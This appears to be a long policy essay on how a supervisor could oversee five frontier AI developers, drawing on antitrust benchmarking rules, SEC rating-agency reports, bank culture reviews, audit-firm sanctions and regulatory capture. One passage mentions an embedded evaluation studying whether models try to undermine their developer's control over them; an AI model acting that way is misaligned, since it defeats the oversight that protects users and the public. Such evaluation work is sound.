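American antitrust officials once published a rule that fits five firms almost exactly. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) included a "safety zone" for surveys of what health-care providers charged and paid their staff. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge providers for taking part in a survey that met these conditions:

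- a third party, such as a university or a government agency, managed it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five providers contributed to each figure
- no provider's data made up more than 25 per cent of a figure, after weighting
- readers could not work out what any one provider charged or paid

A simple average of five developers would meet the numerical conditions, since each contributes 20 per cent. If the supervisor weighted the average by staff, a developer with 2,000 of the group's 5,000 relevant employees would contribute 40 per cent and exceed the limit. If one developer declined to take part, no figure would meet the conditions.

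Leave-one-out comparisons would not qualify either. A supervisor who tells a developer the average score of the other four gives it a figure based on only four contributors. But withholding that figure achieves little, because the developer can calculate it from its own score and the average of all five.

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote the conditions to stop competitors from using shared data to coordinate prices or wages. The age limit makes sense for prices, which soon go out of date, but does little to hide a developer whose culture and staff are much the same three months later. A supervisor's survey about whether engineers speak up is also far from the agencies' concern, though a comparison of salaries or planned release dates would be much closer.

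The Justice Department withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, according to Reed Smith's *Department of Justice withdraws long-standing health care policy statements* (2023). The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* called the policy "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing and said officials would judge cases individually. The policy had been influential well beyond health care, and Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* warned that the withdrawal could affect benchmarking in every industry.

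AI developers that wanted to exchange culture data with each other could therefore not rely on the old conditions for legal protection in the United States. A supervisor could still check its own figures against the numerical limits. This would prevent the worst mistakes, such as publishing an average of three developers' scores, but if an average covered five developers, four of them could still pool their scores and work out the fifth's.

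### How the SEC reports on a few rating agencies

The SEC faces the same problem because US law requires it to examine each registered credit rating agency annually and to publish a summary of the main findings. In its January 2025 report, the SEC (2025) divided the ten registered agencies, legally known as NRSROs, by revenue into three large, three medium and four small ones, and named the members of each group. It then listed findings under labels such as "Large NRSRO #1", in random order within each group. Each agency also received a private letter about its own findings.

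An outsider who guesses which large agency is "#1" has a one in three chance of being right. The agencies can do better, because each recognises its own entry. A large agency that knows it is "#3" has only two candidates for "#1". The SEC also disclosed that it had no findings for one medium agency and one small one. That medium agency could tell that the two medium entries described its two competitors.

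The findings contain details that colleagues would recognise. At one large agency, an analyst had voted on a company's credit rating while owning its securities. The agency itself reported this to the SEC, suspended the analyst and later dismissed them. Anyone who had worked with the analyst would know which agency this was. They would then know that the next finding under the same label, about a director who had not obtained clearance for three share transactions, concerned the same agency.

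A supervisor of AI developers could avoid this by listing findings by subject, without linking those from the same company. A reader who recognised the company behind one finding could not then use it to identify the company's other findings. But the public could not tell whether ten problems were spread across five developers or all came from one.

The SEC has also published averages for these groups. The contents page of SEC (2022) lists a chart of the average number of findings at large, medium and small agencies from 2016 to 2021. If an average covers three agencies, each can work out the combined total for the other two, and any two that share their numbers can work out the third's.

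Despite these weaknesses, the reports are useful. Readers learn what went wrong, what the SEC staff recommended and, for the most serious findings, how the rating agency responded. That is much more than the Irish public learned about the failings at its banks, but investors still cannot tell which rating agency to trust less.

The SEC does name firms when it takes formal action, and its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists orders under the name of the firm or person concerned. Staff can refer an examination finding to the enforcement division, but the finding is only the staff's view and has not been tested in a formal proceeding. This is a good reason to name firms only at the stage of formal action, and it applies even more to findings about culture, which depend heavily on examiners' judgment.

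### Choosing who may read the findings

A supervisor of AI developers could report its findings in several ways, each with a different compromise between getting people to speak openly, protecting commercial secrets and informing the public.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General report, with private letters | patterns across the industry | nobody outside knows which firm has which problem |
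| Confidential comparisons for all firms | nothing | the readers are competitors |
| Delayed publication | details of past events | the public may learn of a danger too late |
| Naming firms | each firm's results | staff and managers speak less openly |

The Irish regulator published a general report and wrote to the banks privately. The Irish Banking Culture Board did much the same with its staff survey, sending each bank its own results and publishing those for the industry as a whole. With this approach, managers can admit a weakness in an interview without expecting to read about it in the newspaper, and the public report need not mention products or plans. But one senator complained at the October hearing that banks had "many places to hide" because the public received no information about individual banks, and also thought the language of the culture report was too academic. Some vagueness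 is unavoidable when a report can't include anything that would fit only one of five banks.

A supervisor can confidentially tell all the firms how they differ. The Federal Reserve requires its staff to share such comparisons with the banks they reviewed. This gives boards the information they need to judge their own firm. But for AI developers, this option poses the greatest risk to commercial secrets. If the supervisor compared how many weeks each developer tests a model before release, competitors could use the figures to predict one another's launches. The supervisor could instead give each developer its own result and a rounded average. It would still need to publish something, because otherwise nobody outside could tell whether it was being too lenient.

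Delaying publication mostly solves the problem of revealing commercial secrets. A planned release is no longer secret once the model is on sale, and a security weakness matters less once the company has fixed it. The SEC's January 2025 report mostly covers what the rating agencies did in 2023, so the events were one to two years old when it was published. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the next edition as appearing in April 2026, a longer gap. Such delays may be acceptable for rating agencies, but an AI developer could release several models in that time, and customers might learn of a careless release only after the company had replaced the model.

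Delaying publication does less to make people speak openly. An engineer who criticises her manager in 2027 may still work for him when the supervisor publishes in 2028. Delay also does not make a developer harder to recognise, because the group of developers is no larger. It may even make the developer easier to recognise if former employees have by then described the same events in interviews or in court.

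A supervisor that names firms gives customers, investors and legislators the most useful information and avoids casting suspicion on firms that did nothing wrong. Naming also adds public pressure, which can help get a firm to act. But it encourages firms to coach their staff, which worried the air traffic researchers, and managers may involve lawyers in every interview. The supervisor's next review could then report better results but be less accurate.

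A supervisor can use different options for different findings. It could immediately publish weaknesses common to all five developers, and describe good practices with the developer's name if the developer agrees. It would raise problems at a single company in a private letter, and publish only the number of findings on each subject and how many the companies had since resolved. The supervisor would name a company after a formal decision against it, or sooner if people needed a warning to protect themselves. For example, if a developer ignored evidence that users could easily use its model to attack hospitals, hospitals would need to know which model.

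Before publishing, the supervisor can test whether readers recognise the firms. It could give the draft to ten people who know the industry but have not seen the evidence, and ask them to match each unnamed finding to one of the five developers. If they guessed at random and independently, six or more would match a given finding correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. If six or more people do match a finding correctly, it probably contains a detail that identifies the firm, and the supervisor should rewrite it.

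Readers who suspect the same company of everything will sometimes guess right, so the supervisor should check whether they name different companies for different findings. The supervisor should also read the draft as each developer would, with that developer's own results beside it, because competitors can recognise more than outsiders can.

The supervisor can promise not to name developers, but it should not promise that nobody will recognise them, because it cannot guarantee that. If it does, and a developer discovers after the first report that the promise could not be kept, the developer's managers will be more guarded during the next review.

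### Protecting the people who answer

Hiding a company's name does not protect its staff from their own employer. The private letter is the most detailed document a supervisor writes, and it goes to the people best able to recognise who said what. In the Irish review, an unattributed quotation in the public report could have come from any of 75 interviewees, but in a letter to one bank it would have come from one of about 15, most of whom worked with the executives reading it. The supervisor therefore needs to protect individuals most carefully in the private letters, even though it names the company there.

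Staff, like firms, can be recognised when numbers are small. Suppose eight of the 12 people in a safety team say they can question a release date. The supervisor also reports that eight of the 11 who have been there longer than a year said this. The manager can now work out that the only newcomer said no. To prevent this, the supervisor could report only one breakdown for each team and combine small teams that do similar work.

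A minimum team size does not hide individual answers if everybody gives the same one. If a report shows that none of the 20 people in a team feel able to criticise their manager, the manager knows how each of them answered. The supervisor could report such a result as "fewer than a quarter", which gives the company enough to act on.

Interviews are harder to disguise because what people know and how they speak can identify them. If only two engineers knew about a failed test, any account of it must have come from one of them, however the supervisor words it. The supervisor can look for the same fact in emails or test logs and cite those instead. If it finds no other evidence, it should ask the engineer before using her account and warn her that her manager may guess the source.

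These precautions can make a finding too vague to be useful. A company can do little if it learns only that someone somewhere is afraid to report mistakes. Suppose three people in one safety team describe being shouted at for delaying a launch. The supervisor could tell the company that staff in several teams involved in launches fear blame for delays, and ask it to change how managers review such decisions. That would be enough for the company to start. If the supervisor thinks the particular manager has to change, it may need to open a formal inquiry with legal protection against retaliation, because describing his conduct would indicate who was there.

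Executives have a weaker claim to anonymity when the finding concerns their own decisions. If a supervisor names a developer and reports that its chief executive overruled the safety team, readers can identify the chief executive, but the finding is about how that person used their power. At the October hearing, Irish officials argued for a law to stop senior bankers from escaping responsibility by saying that they had not seen an email or taken part in a decision. A chief executive should be able to see the evidence and reply before publication, but should not be told which members of the safety team supplied it.

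Some of the SEC's findings fall between these two cases. Some independent directors of a large agency had used personal email accounts for confidential business. Directors are responsible for oversight, so they can't expect the same protection as a junior analyst. But if the SEC had named the agency, readers could have looked up its few independent directors and suspected all of them, including any who had followed the rules. A supervisor that names an AI developer should recheck each finding for people it might expose. If it finds that one member of a three-person committee ignored a warning, it can either report the failure as the committee's or, after hearing the member's reply, name that person so that readers don't suspect the other two.

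## Getting a firm to act when it has few peers

A firm can ignore a private letter, so a supervisor needs leverage, meaning the ability to get a firm to change through persuasion, comparison, publicity or sanctions. With only five developers, comparisons are less persuasive and the heaviest sanctions are harder to use.

### How comparison persuades a board

After a comparison, directors can no longer excuse a problem by saying that every firm has it. They also see that a better result is possible, and few directors like to trail a competitor. But they still have to accept that the finding describes their own firm, and bank supervisors get directors to accept this mostly through conversation and repeated visits.

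DNB's staff describe their culture examinations as holding up a mirror to a board. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 DNB officials, executives and advisers about how boards react. One banker disliked the remarks about their leadership style but found them useful. DNB's staff recalled a board member who was openly angry about a report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. In another case, they returned and found little change and lasting resentment.

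Boards may also have listened because they feared a sanction. European banking supervisors must approve directors and top executives in a "fit and proper" test before they take up their posts. DNB's staff said their culture findings were not directly connected to this test, but many bankers didn't believe them, and one regarded every meeting with DNB as part of it. A lawyer who had advised many boards thought far less would have changed if bankers hadn't believed the findings could affect the test.

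The interviewees were volunteers, so nobody knows how common these reactions are. If the lawyer is right, a supervisor of AI developers who copied only DNB's conversations would get weaker results than DNB did. Some Dutch bankers also objected that an unspoken threat gives officials power that no legislature has approved. A supervisor of AI developers should therefore have a sanction set out in law and tell executives in advance which findings could count against them.

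### What directors can reply when there are few peers

Directors can easily argue that a small benchmark is unrepresentative. Suppose a developer answers 60 per cent of its staff's safety reports on time, and the other four developers answer 95, 90, 85 and 50 per cent, an average of 80. The directors object that the two best are divisions of much larger companies. Without those two, the average falls to 67.5. If the directors also exclude the developer on 85 per cent because it is in another country, only the one on 50 per cent remains, and their own company looks good by comparison. Removing the same three results from a group of sixty with an average of 80 would lower the average by about half a point.

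Each of a board's objections to its peer group may be reasonable. The supervisor can ask every board to put its objections in writing before anyone has seen the results. A board that accepted all four comparators at that stage will find it awkward to reject three of them once the results are known.

A few firms can also coordinate their resistance more easily than many can. Five firms form only ten pairs that have to trust one another, while sixty form 1,770. All five might refuse a voluntary survey, or insist that the same question is too sensitive to answer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to set standards and test advanced models before release. Such a body could spread good practice, but it could also set its standards at whatever level the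 least careful member will accept.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body that would make and enforce rules under government supervision. It predicts that rivalry will weaken such resistance, because every rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will gain when officials enforce it. This is plausible for a rule on releasing model weights, which would hardly affect a developer that keeps its models closed. It is less plausible for a rule that would slow all developers about equally, and the supervisor should expect them to resist such a rule together.

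Having few firms does help the supervisor in some ways. A senior official can meet all five boards in person, as one did after the Irish culture review, and can remember what each chief executive promised. Directors find it harder to dismiss an official who can describe how their company handled three particular fault reports than one who presents only an average.

### Two audit firms that were hard to replace

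The audit industry is a good test of whether governments dare to punish a firm that others rely on. In March 2002, US prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about the collapsed energy company Enron. Clients were already leaving when a jury convicted the firm in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies in the United States, where it had employed about 28,000 people. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

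Three months after that ruling, KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. By then, only four firms could audit most of the largest companies. Prosecutors filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it if KPMG paid $456 million, restricted its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can harm innocent employees and even the national economy. The court dismissed the charge in January 2007.

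The Andersen and KPMG cases support the fear that a firm with few substitutes will escape the heaviest penalty. They don't prove it, because KPMG confessed while Andersen fought the charge in court, and that could also explain why KPMG was treated less harshly. KPMG still paid a large sum and had to give up profitable work, so the prosecutors' main concession was to let it survive.

Prosecutors also charged individuals, which did not threaten anyone's supply of audits. But a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG employees because the government had pressured the firm to stop paying their legal fees. So a supervisor that wants to hold an AI executive personally responsible should not use its power over the company to weaken that person's defence.

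### The twelve-month rule for audit firms

American law gives audit firms an incentive to fix problems privately. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). If its inspectors criticise a firm's system of quality control, the PCAOB keeps that part of the inspection report private for twelve months. It stays private permanently if the firm addresses the criticism to the PCAOB's satisfaction within that time, but otherwise the PCAOB can publish it.

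The rule suits an industry with few firms because the threatened penalty is embarrassment, which does not leave anyone without an auditor. But firms have not always corrected problems in time. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte from a May 2008 report, which described a culture that tolerated auditors relying too heavily on what a client's managers told them. The PCAOB also published criticisms of PwC in 2013.

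The rule's success rate is hard to estimate because the published criticisms give only a minimum number of failures. If a criticism is still private after twelve months, the firm may have corrected it, or the PCAOB may still be deciding. In Deloitte's case, the PCAOB didn't decide until more than three years after the report. A correction that satisfies inspectors may also exist mainly on paper.

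An AI supervisor could adopt the rule with two changes. It could set different deadlines for different problems, such as three months to fix late answers to safety reports and a year to fix staff distrust of the process. It could also publish how many findings it had made, how many it had closed and how many were overdue, so that outsiders could calculate the rate.

### Sanctions that keep a supplier in business

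Hospitals, banks and government departments may depend on a developer's models. If a supervisor's only serious sanction is to close the company, the directors can assume that the supervisor will never use it. The supervisor needs smaller sanctions that it can use.

Thomas would divide sanctions between two bodies. The industry body would impose the lighter ones, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The government supervisor would handle major violations, with large fines or the suspension of a model already in use. Officials could then respond to a modest failing without threatening the company's survival. The drawback is that companies would help run the body that imposes the lighter sanctions on them.

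Governments have already restricted individual AI models. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Because the settlements were informal, other companies can learn little from them about how to avoid the same treatment.

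AI supervisors could borrow two more ideas from banking. DNB's most feared sanction falls on directors, because a bank can replace its directors more easily than customers can replace their bank. Large banks must also write "living wills", plans that show how the authorities could close them without wider damage. A supervisor could ask each AI developer for a similar plan that lists the essential services that depend on its models and explains how each would continue if a model were withdrawn. The plan would protect customers and make a threat of suspension more credible to directors.

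### OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. No regulator had required either commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites supportive posts from the heads of five companies.

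Both companies then took some action. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests.

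OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than an employee has. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another safety research group said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

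*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further restrictions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

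These restrictions would matter more in a review of culture than in a technical test. Apollo can check a claim about a model by running the model again. If an engineer says that her manager discourages bad news, her account may be the only evidence, and the company under review would decide whether to confirm it.

Peer pressure therefore seems to have helped outsiders gain access, but on weaker terms than Altman had promised. How much it helped is uncertain, because OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face breach and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

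Anthropic has not met every condition in the open letter either. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, although the two companies already had a joint business group. A developer that matched Anthropic exactly would have the same weakness.

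A supervisor can make companies' pledges to give evaluators access easier to compare by publishing a short list of terms the pledges should cover: whom evaluators may interview, which messages they may read, who pays them and who can remove text from their reports. People would then notice if two companies used the phrase "employee-like access" for very different arrangements.

Competition for staff can also spread a practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that encouraging rivals to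 match Anthropic helps little if Anthropic's own practice is inadequate. Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this account, but a supervisor could test it by asking rivals' recruiters what candidates tell them.

### When a company waits for its competitors

A developer can also cite its competitors as a reason to be less careful. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety plan, promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company weakened this commitment and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A supervisor who compared the leading developers' willingness to pause might find that each was waiting for the others to pause first.

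Anthropic did slow down later that year. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, from November to January (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*). Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company was moving engineers to safety and security work, and would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January. Smaller research projects continued.

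Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The proposal concerned future limits, whereas Anthropic had changed its own schedule. Amodei himself argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

Anthropic's delay does not show whether it would pause while trailing a competitor, which is when the February condition would matter. The six weeks had not passed by early December, so it was also too soon to know whether the company would keep to its plan or whether its rivals would follow.

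A supervisor could help by asking all five developers for the same precaution at the same time and checking that each had taken it. No company would then have to trust its competitors' promises. The White House accord does part of this by setting common deadlines, including 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls, as Reuters reported. Nobody can enforce these deadlines, however. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay their products might break competition law, and Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for coordination on safety.

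### Capture

Capture occurs when a supervisor drifts towards the interests of the firms it oversees. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or they may gradually adopt the outlook of people they meet every week. Both dangers are greater when there are few firms. An AI specialist who leaves the supervisor has only a handful of developers to join, and Thomas estimates that hiring a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. An official who spends years with one developer may come to see its habits as the normal way to build AI.

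Oversight can suffer when staff move from a regulator to a firm it inspects. KPMG hired former staff of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of its auditors then improved their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI developer that learned which decisions a supervisor planned to trace could similarly improve its records of them in advance.

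Private evaluators of AI companies face similar temptations. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cool-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest.

Wills lists several remedies, drawn largely from banking:

- moving officials to another firm at least every five years
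- making them wait several years before joining a firm they supervised
- dividing responsibility among agencies, so that a company would have to win over more than one
- having outsiders review the supervisor's work
- appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions

There is good evidence that it matters which agency examines a firm. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings each gave the same banks and found that federal examiners lowered them almost twice as often as state examiners did. The paper attributed the difference partly to how much weight the states gave to the local economy, and found no support for the idea that officials were lenient to get jobs in banking. A second agency may therefore notice problems that the first excuses, even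 if nobody is corrupt.

This supports dividing responsibility, but it provides little evidence about whether rotating staff within one agency works. With rotation, each new official must learn how the company makes decisions. A supervisor with a team of 15 could replace three people each year, so that everyone moves within five years and 12 members always have some experience of the company. But after moving among five developers, an official may still see everything from the industry's point of view. To correct for that, the supervisor needs reviewers from other fields, such as nuclear or aviation inspectors, to read a sample of its cases and identify any they would have treated more severely.

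The design of an industry body could also limit capture. Thomas would have independent members outnumber industry members on its board by two or three, and let all developers elect the industry members jointly instead of giving each company a seat. Computing providers would pay the fees that fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. FINRA, the American securities body he takes as a model, has 12 public board members and 10 from the industry. This design protects against direct control, but it would do less to prevent board members from coming to share the companies' assumptions.

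### Escalating one adverse finding

The developer in the earlier assessment plan answered only 24 of 40 fault reports within the 14 days it had promised. Its executives, unlike its staff, thought it was doing much better. The following proposed sequence combines practices from banking and audit.

| Step | What the case rests on | Use of peer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private letter | the company's promise and its own files | none needed |
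| 2. Meeting with the board | the gap between executives and staff | shows that faster answers are possible |
| 3. Written plan | the company's promise | suggests methods to copy |
| 4. Second check | the company's earlier results | shows whether the whole industry has changed |
| 5. Formal order | a published expectation or a law | supports feasibility only |
| 6. Restriction or personal sanction | a breach of the order and the danger it creates | none |

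The letter lists the 16 late reports and gives the company 30 days to correct any errors. The supervisor leaves out the other developers at this stage, because the directors could otherwise spend the month arguing about whether those companies are comparable.

At the board meeting, the supervisor asks the directors what share of reports they think the firm answered on time, then shows them the files. Peer evidence is most useful if the directors reply that nobody could investigate such faults in 14 days, because the supervisor can then tell them that most of the other developers answer more than four-fifths of their reports within that time.

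The board then adopts a plan, names one director to carry it out and sets a date. The supervisor can describe methods that work elsewhere, such as a daily rota of engineers who read new reports, but the company should choose its own, because if the supervisor dictates a method and it fails, the directors can blame the supervisor.

After six months, an official who did not write the original finding reads every new report. If 27 of 30 were answered on time, the company has kept its promise much better than before. The official should still check whether the answers dealt with the faults, and ask staff whether they trust the process. The supervisor can close the finding on late answers and keep a separate finding on trust open for another year.

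If little has changed, the supervisor needs a legal power to order the company to act, and an expectation that applies to all five developers. The company's own promise may be too weak to support an order, because the company might by now have rewritten it to say that it will answer "as soon as practicable". The other developers' results do not support one either, because no company has a duty to match its competitors. The supervisor should publish the expectation no later than the board meeting, since a company can fairly object to a standard that appears only after it has fallen short.

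If the company disobeys the order, the supervisor could prevent it from releasing its next model until it has answered every open fault report about that model. This ties the sanction to the danger and lets existing customers keep their current service. If one executive repeatedly blocked the answers, the supervisor could hold a hearing and then bar that person from responsibility for safety. It would announce either decision publicly. It would consider revoking the company's licence only if narrower restrictions had failed and essential customers could switch to another provider.

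If one of the 16 late reports describes a serious danger that still exists, the supervisor should restrict the model the same day and discuss the company's culture afterwards, instead of following these steps in order.
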